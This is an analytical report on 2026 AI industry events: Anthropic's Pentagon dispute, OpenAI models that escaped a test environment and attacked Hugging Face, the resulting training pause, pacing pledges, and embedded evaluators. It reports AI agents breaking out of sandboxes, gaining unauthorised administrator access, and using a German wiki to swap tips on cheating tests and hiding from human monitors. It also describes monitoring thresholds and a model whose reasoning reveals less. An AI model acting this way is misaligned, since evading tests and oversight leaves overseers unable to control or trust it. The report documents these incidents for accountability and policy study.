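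Workers have probably lost bargaining power since 2018. Google laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, and the firings a year later showed that it would punish protest. Lost bargaining power explains less at OpenAI, whose researchers were still hard to replace in 2026. But the 2026 letter included no threat to leave like the one that helped bring Altman back in 2023.

Microsoft's employees failed less than a year after Google's succeeded, so political climate can't be the whole explanation either. But by 2026 the government had made it riskier for a company to concede to its employees. Google could leave Maven and still sell other services to the Pentagon. After Hegseth's January order, a company that accepted its employees' demands for firm limits risked losing all its AI business with the military, and after 27 February it also risked a designation like Anthropic's. This greater risk seems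 the best explanation for the later failures, though the evidence is only moderate because the cases are few and differ in several ways.

Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court, filing a brief in California in their personal capacities on the day it sued. Lin cited a brief in which 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. She used it as evidence that the punishment would frighten others into silence. The brief did not change what OpenAI or Google was selling to the Pentagon.

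### Why Anthropic did not give way

Other companies in this history made concessions when resisting looked expensive. Anthropic stood to lose more than most. It told the California court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about working with a company the government had blacklisted.

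Anthropic said in the lawsuit that it kept the two limits because giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company would be expected to say that in court, but Amodei had given Michael much the same reasons in private emails weeks before the ultimatum. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which he would hardly have done if the limits were a tactic to get a better price.

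Anthropic also had practical reasons to refuse. Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and weapons in an essay that January, so backing down would have been conspicuous. Some of the safety-minded staff the company had recruited might also have left if it had agreed. And unlike a pause, refusing did not slow the development of its models.

The threat may also not have seemed fully credible. Hegseth's two threats undermined each other, and Anthropic had a good chance of getting a judge to intervene. It obtained its first injunction less than four weeks after Trump's order, before it had suffered most of the losses it feared. Lin thought that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic, because the government later said it would have worried about tampering regardless of what the contract allowed. That argument is less persuasive for February, when Hegseth had offered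 to drop the threat if Anthropic signed.

There is moderate evidence that Anthropic's principles were a major reason for the refusal. The emails support this, but no public account of the board's discussions shows how much the company also counted on its lawyers, its staff and its users' approval.

### Who should decide on lawful military use

The government's case rests on a serious principle, democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei was not elected. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Lin summarises the Pentagon's position that it, "not a private company", must decide what its AI tools can safely do. If every supplier set its own forbidden uses, soldiers could face different rules depending on whose software they were using.

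As a practical example, Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A commander might reasonably find that intolerable. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

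Amodei had publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions", but Anthropic maintained that it could still choose what to sell. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to pick another supplier. Michael himself admitted that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, which is a good reason to find more suppliers but not to punish Anthropic.

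The principle is stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on weapons. Whether Claude can control a weapon reliably is largely a technical question, and Anthropic knows a lot about how Claude fails. Amodei's view on whether surveillance law is adequate deserves no special authority, because that is a political question. But even if Congress permits a form of surveillance, a particular company is not obliged to help with it.

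The government's argument therefore justifies ending the contract, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, but not forbidding defence contractors to buy Claude for work unrelated to the military. Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide whether the government could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits.

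## The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026

In July 2026, concern turned to what models might do by themselves, after OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Over the next few weeks, OpenAI paused some of its training and found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but they seem to have caused different parts of the pause.

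### The order of events

The breach peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an AI agent had attacked the company. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI didn't know who the attacker was either. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own models were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) announced stricter controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity".

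On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. On 18 August, it gave a fuller account of what it had stopped, including some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which it had paused for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed | Reason OpenAI gave |
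|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | In a limited form "fairly quickly", then case by case | The incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | No date published | After two weeks | Hardening its research systems after the incident |
| Astra work that fell short of new security controls | 7 August | Case by case, with much of it still paused on 18 August | Astra's test results |
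| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | No date published | 28 August | Stronger safeguards and more evidence that the model would behave as intended |

Smaller training runs and tests continued, along with other research and product work. OpenAI gave safety research priority when it moved paused work to more secure systems. On 1 September, two days before it released Astra, OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

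OpenAI wrote that the new security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach cost $4 million to $15 million. The delays to research may have cost more.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which before July had covered only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

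### The incident or the test result

OpenAI told reporters that it was not simply reacting to the breach. That may be true of the new safeguards as a whole, but it does not describe the two-week pause well.

On 18 August OpenAI wrote about the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause lasted a full two weeks and was over by then, it began no later than 4 August. But OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be at the Critical level until the night of 6 August, so that test result could have caused the pause only if OpenAI rounded eleven or twelve days up to two weeks. In September OpenAI also wrote that it had paused this training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its systems. This is moderate evidence that the breach caused the pause. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the dates or an insider had publicly described the decision.

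There is strong evidence that the breach caused the first pause, on research runs with code or internet tools. OpenAI imposed it immediately after the incident, well before it reached its conclusion about Astra, and the pause covered the kind of work in which the models had escaped.

The Astra restrictions had a different cause, and there is strong evidence that it was the test result. OpenAI had promised special treatment for Critical models in April 2025, almost 16 months earlier, and it announced the restrictions the day after reaching its conclusion about Astra. The restrictions applied specifically to Astra, which had played no part in the breach, and to cybersecurity work.

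Still, the breach probably made OpenAI more cautious about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from Astra's family had obtained unauthorised administrator access in a separate test. OpenAI therefore had reason to doubt that its existing systems could contain a stronger model. The hold on the largest run is the hardest to attribute, because either event could have led OpenAI to seek the better security and further evidence of good behaviour it gave as reasons for the hold.

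A breach did not always lead to a pause. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that summer that their models had got into outside systems (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Yet Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August, maintaining that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI may have acted because its own breach was more serious, or because the worrying results from Astra arrived soon afterwards.

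OpenAI also had a reason to look careful. In late July it was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The evidence that this affected the pause is weak. Opinion among AI researchers may have influenced how OpenAI described the pause, since safety experts had signed a letter after the hack that used the term "pacing", and the term appeared again in the companies' pledges that September.

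### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let the rest continue.

The first of two defenses of this is that OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was at the Critical level. It confirmed that Astra was at that level on 1 September, after further tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working attacks on both. But the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical, so uncertainty did not excuse it from acting.

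The second defence is that OpenAI specified the safeguards immediately. On 7 August it listed measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. If that list counted as the Critical standard, the obligation to halt ended the day it began. However, OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined its stronger requirements over several weeks and had only "started implementing" them. It is unclear whether OpenAI did any Astra training before the requirements that applied to it were complete.

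OpenAI was also behind its own schedule for updating the framework. It had written in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level, which would have given it time to decide on the safeguards before it needed them. This was an expectation, not a firm promise. But OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, Axios reported, and it already had a model that might need the strictest rules.

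So OpenAI partly kept the commitment. It delayed valuable work and accepted lasting drawbacks under a largely voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI needed further safeguards to release Astra, and at first limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also wrote a new test, based on the breach, of whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems. In the simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack them 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

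That result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. This makes Astra harder to monitor, even though OpenAI had spent much of the summer expanding its monitoring. OpenAI's monitors also examine a model's actions and internal activity, so they may still catch a problem.

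### How much outsiders contributed

Hugging Face probably had more influence than any other outsider. OpenAI wrote in its July statement that its security team had discovered the suspicious activity internally, but the alert that led to this discovery came three days after Hugging Face went public and almost a week after the attack ended. OpenAI later admitted that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

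OpenAI might have traced the attack to its own models without help, but it is less certain that the company would have told the public. By the time OpenAI found out, Hugging Face was investigating and law enforcement had a report, so staying quiet would have been a large risk.

OpenAI's handling of an earlier incident supports this suspicion. In the spring, AI agents spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. They swapped tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Their activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. Unnamed employees told Reuters that the company had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and did not say when it had learned of the incident.

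There is moderate evidence that Hugging Face's disclosure caused OpenAI's admission in July, or at least made it come sooner. The wiki's owners had not publicly accused OpenAI as Hugging Face had, and OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it in September. However, the wiki incident was also much less serious, which may be another reason OpenAI had not disclosed it.

The researchers who uncovered the wiki incident can't have influenced the summer pause, because their findings came out after the largest run had restarted. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, two of them found the incident by searching the internet. Their group, the Nightingale collective, soon identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more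 websites, researchers say*).

The reports helped to get a new promise from OpenAI, which announced that it was developing a framework for reporting such incidents and would publish it within weeks. The evidence for their influence is moderate. OpenAI made the promise in its response to the reports, where it defended itself by saying that the industry had no standard for disclosure. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, but Ryan says it refused to answer.

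OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline or sent the report only when the story was about to appear.

METR's investigation also came too late to have caused the pause. Two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, after the two-week pause had ended and two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run. The investigators may have privately influenced the decision to restart, but nothing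 public suggests they did.

METR did push for more openness. The Decoder reported that, soon after OpenAI's admission, METR called on AI companies to log incidents like this one and investigate the worst in depth. OpenAI then gave the investigators about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, including their unedited reasoning, and METR called this "an excellent precedent". The investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of why the models had attacked Hugging Face.

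However, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators' report covers 26 June to 13 July, but most of the records they received were from the last week. They did not examine a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and have to stay on good terms with them. Both criticisms are fair, although the investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

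OpenAI published a 37-page account the same day. Hugging Face had released a detailed one four weeks earlier, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to do the same. OpenAI had already promised a report by then, so the pressure may have affected how much the report included more than whether OpenAI published one.

### Earlier decisions based on companies' own tests

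Companies had previously restricted models because of their own tests, without a breach. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it added its stronger ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. A month later, OpenAI announced tighter controls as its models approached the High threshold for biology. OpenAI cited this precedent when it restricted Astra. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at hacking, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive use.

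These cases suggest that OpenAI would have put some restrictions on Astra even if Hugging Face had never been attacked. The companies had a framework or a test result to act on, and they could afford the measures. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 to everyone and offer Mythos Preview to some customers.

Neither company announced a pause in training in any of those earlier cases. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Astra might be the first case of a leading developer slowing down because of what its own AI could do. The lack of earlier announced pauses fits the view that OpenAI would not have stopped training for two weeks without the breach. But it doesn't prove this, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt only at the Critical level, which none of its earlier models had reached.

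## The July 2026 staff statement, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the pacing pledges

In late July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help find ways of slowing AI development. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it. Only Anthropic made a specific new safety promise that day, and the main ideas in that promise predated Coxon's resignation.

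### What the staff asked for in July

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need "the option to buy time", but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet.

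The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure on 28 July, and *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher one the next day. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed. Elon Musk had pointedly stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

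The July 2026 staff statement differed from the staff campaign that got Google to leave Project Maven in 2018. Its signatories were lobbying the government instead of their employers, and some of them helped to run the companies. John Schulman, the chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines, went further and wrote in a comment that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

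The White House was already working with AI companies on confidential safety measures by 5 August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc". In August it also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but it had still not published the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework covers testing, whereas the staff had requested an international effort. President Trump largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*).

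There is no public sign that the statement changed what any company did in the six weeks after its release. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but its own breach and test results explain the pause better than the statement does. Anthropic did not join the pause, although Amodei had signed the statement.

### 8–9 September: Coxon resigns and his colleagues reply

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. On the evening of 8 September, he announced on X that he had resigned. In seven posts, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

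Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought competition made the companies' safety work inadequate, but did not call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems, and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the personal blog article *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which came with a similar warning, drew about 6 million views, and researcher Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Paddo thinks Coxon's posts spread so much further because people still working at the companies publicly agreed with him.

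Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two safety staff members said in a personal capacity that the companies should slow down.

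These replies are stronger evidence for Coxon's claim about what AI researchers fear than for his claim that the companies are irresponsible. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic was trying its best is hard to reconcile with the second claim. His 10% figure is a personal judgement.

### 9–11 September: Congress reacts

On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House of Representatives, called for a special session of Congress on AI. By Friday dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had demanded urgent action, as Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports. Their proposals varied widely:

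- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into their AI systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders had begun drafting it before Coxon resigned, according to paddo.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI.

Three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate also backed the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

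A new law was still unlikely that autumn. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats were talking about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. Some were unconvinced by the warning, including one senior Democrat who said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

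### 12 September: four leaders endorse pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday. He wrote that two things had convinced him "over the last few months" that AI companies must slow down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

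His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside safety assessors permanent access like an employee's.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that they would start with matters in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

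Musk endorsed the essay an hour later. Sam Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. Berkowitz wrote that industry moguls had "vowed to limit themselves", but only one of the four companies made a specific safety commitment in the statements he describes.

| Company | What its leader said | What the company newly promised that day |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: companies must slow the pace of AI development | Permanent embedded evaluators, with immediate effect |
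| SpaceXAI | Musk: "Dario is right." | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI | Altman: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." | Nothing specific on pacing, though it would not go public in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: the direction is correct, but the details "need working through" | Nothing specific |

### What Anthropic's commitment covered

According to Nolan, Anthropic's evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Amodei wanted them to check whether Anthropic was following its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

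In theory, this was a large improvement on METR's brief investigation at OpenAI in August, whose limits OpenAI had set. A company would also find it harder to keep permanent evaluators away from incidents it preferred not to discuss.

But Anthropic did not promise to slow down by itself. Amodei wrote that the second step, which included the limits on progress, required the whole industry. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This was close to the position Anthropic took in February, when it dropped its pause commitment because rivals might continue development.

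Anthropic often can't tell how careful its competitors are, and embedded evaluators could help with that. If every company let them in, each could find out whether the others were keeping an agreement. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any pacing commitment. It would work only if his rivals also let evaluators in, and on 12 September they endorsed his general direction without promising to do so.

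### OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026

OpenAI had been preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. When Fortune asked about the timing, Altman answered, "I would say not 2026." He said that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety, alignment and cooperation between the industry and governments, and that this would be an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He thought OpenAI would be better off doing this work as a private company.

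Fortune released the interview on Saturday, but Altman gave it on Friday, so Amodei's published essay can't have prompted the decision. Coxon's resignation might have. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) notes that fears of AI doom had grown in the preceding days. But OpenAI was also facing lawsuits and state investigations, which could have made it harder to sell shares. The evidence for Altman's explanation is weak because it rests on his word.

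OpenAI's decision to stay private is not a safety commitment, because it doesn't oblige the company to test a model more carefully or release it later. It may, however, reduce the pressure to satisfy shareholders every quarter.

### Did the resignation cause the pledges?

Coxon resigned on Tuesday, by Friday much of Washington was alarmed, and on Saturday Amodei published his plan. This timing suggests that the resignation may have prompted the plan, but does not prove it. On Sunday Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

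No public record shows when Amodei started writing the essay or when Anthropic approved the evaluators. But he had signed the July statement more than a month before Coxon resigned, and the essay takes its title from that statement and links to it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that AI was moving much faster than political institutions. Giving outsiders permanent access also raises security and confidentiality questions that would be hard to settle in four days, although Anthropic may have announced the commitment before settling them.

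Amodei's two stated reasons also predated the resignation. The July signatories had warned about automated AI research, and OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach that month. There is moderate evidence that both reasons contributed to Anthropic's commitment, but Amodei had a motive to stress them because they made the plan look like a considered judgement rather than a response to an embarrassing week.

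Comparisons between companies also suggest that the resignation alone doesn't explain the pledges. Coxon's opening post didn't accuse Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI, yet their leaders endorsed the same plan. Earlier researchers had quit with similar warnings, and companies did much less in response. Something else had changed by September, and the summer's incidents are an obvious candidate.

Politics may also have mattered. The elections were 51 days away, data centres were unpopular, and Sanders was proposing something far stricter than pacing. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That is plausible, but the evidence that the elections or any particular bill caused the pledges is weak. None of the four leaders gave avoiding a crackdown as a reason, and Congress was about to leave Washington.

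The evidence that the resignation caused Anthropic's commitment is also weak. The resignation more likely affected the timing and made it easier for the other leaders to join in, because by Saturday endorsing caution was popular and carried little risk for them. The evidence for this influence is moderate, since Axios' reporting connects the uproar with the leaders' statements but no inside account confirms the connection. Amodei's essay is much more clearly the immediate cause of the three endorsements, since Musk quoted it and Altman and Hassabis both mentioned Amodei by name.

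Amodei accepted much of Coxon's account of the problem but did not adopt the remedy he had suggested. Amodei rejected a halt, and his plan let Anthropic decide how fast it worked until others agreed to limits. Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That fairly describes Amodei's remark to CNN, but it undervalues the evaluators' right to publish their findings.

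### Questions about Coxon's account

Critics, including Bolt (2026) in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* on the conservative site Townhall, soon looked into Coxon's background and the publicity around his posts. They asked, among other things, how long he had been at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic", which was accurate as a total but could suggest a long career at each. Solender reports that he left Anthropic after four months. Paddo cites a report that he joined only in July, which would mean ten weeks at most, and some critics said six weeks.

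Solender also reports that Coxon gave up his equity. According to paddo, he left before any of it had vested, so this was a smaller sacrifice than Daniel Kokotajlo made when he left OpenAI.

Other critics suspected an organised campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo replies that the timing shows only a press embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time, which is common when someone wants publicity. Some also claimed that Coxon had links to fellowships funded by safety advocates. Paddo considers these claims weaker, but says nobody had answered them.

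None of this weakens his central claim much, because Hubinger and others who still worked at the companies confirmed it. His short tenure matters more for his judgement of Anthropic, since he worked on pretraining, not alignment, and had little time to see how the company made decisions about safety.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former Trump official, thought the companies might be seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that favor it. On Saturday night he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, it would be clear that their calls for pacing had been either "an election-season psyop" or one more attempt at regulatory capture.

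Sacks also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei had partly conceded this in the essay, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or projects there would pull ahead. So the two men disagree less about whether this danger exists than about whether the American lead is large enough to allow some slowing down for safety.

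In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes regulation and agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing for its own IPO. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve its lead. Amodei himself presented coordination as a way for companies to do more safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

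That gives Anthropic a motive but doesn't show that the motive explains the plan. OpenAI endorsed pacing too, even though it would have little reason to preserve a rival's lead, and staff at several competing companies had asked for the same thing in July. But a company can endorse pacing without acting on it, so Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test of the endorsements. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed training its next model, but on 12 September the company had promised only to let outsiders watch.

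## What the companies did after the September 2026 pledges

By early December 2026, Anthropic had let in outside evaluators, as it had promised in September. It had also delayed training its next model, though the pledge didn't require this. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (SpaceXAI's parent company) had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. There is little public evidence that any of those three slowed down because of the September pledges.

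### Who Anthropic let in

Six days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

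A team from METR followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that their access is comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can, however, make them remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

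So Anthropic has kept this promise so far, though it has had less than three months in which to break it.

### What METR found and could not publish

METR published its first large study from inside Anthropic on 5 November. The pledge can't have prompted the study, because work on it began a month earlier, on 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, that included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

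METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

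Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anyone who wants AI development to slow down could reasonably share that worry, but a company protecting its lead would also give this reason. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

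The most useful result may have been a smaller one, METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) sets out the differences. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement sounded much more certain than the private version, though it wasn't false.

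METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." The timing is weak evidence that METR's review influenced the decision.

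### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

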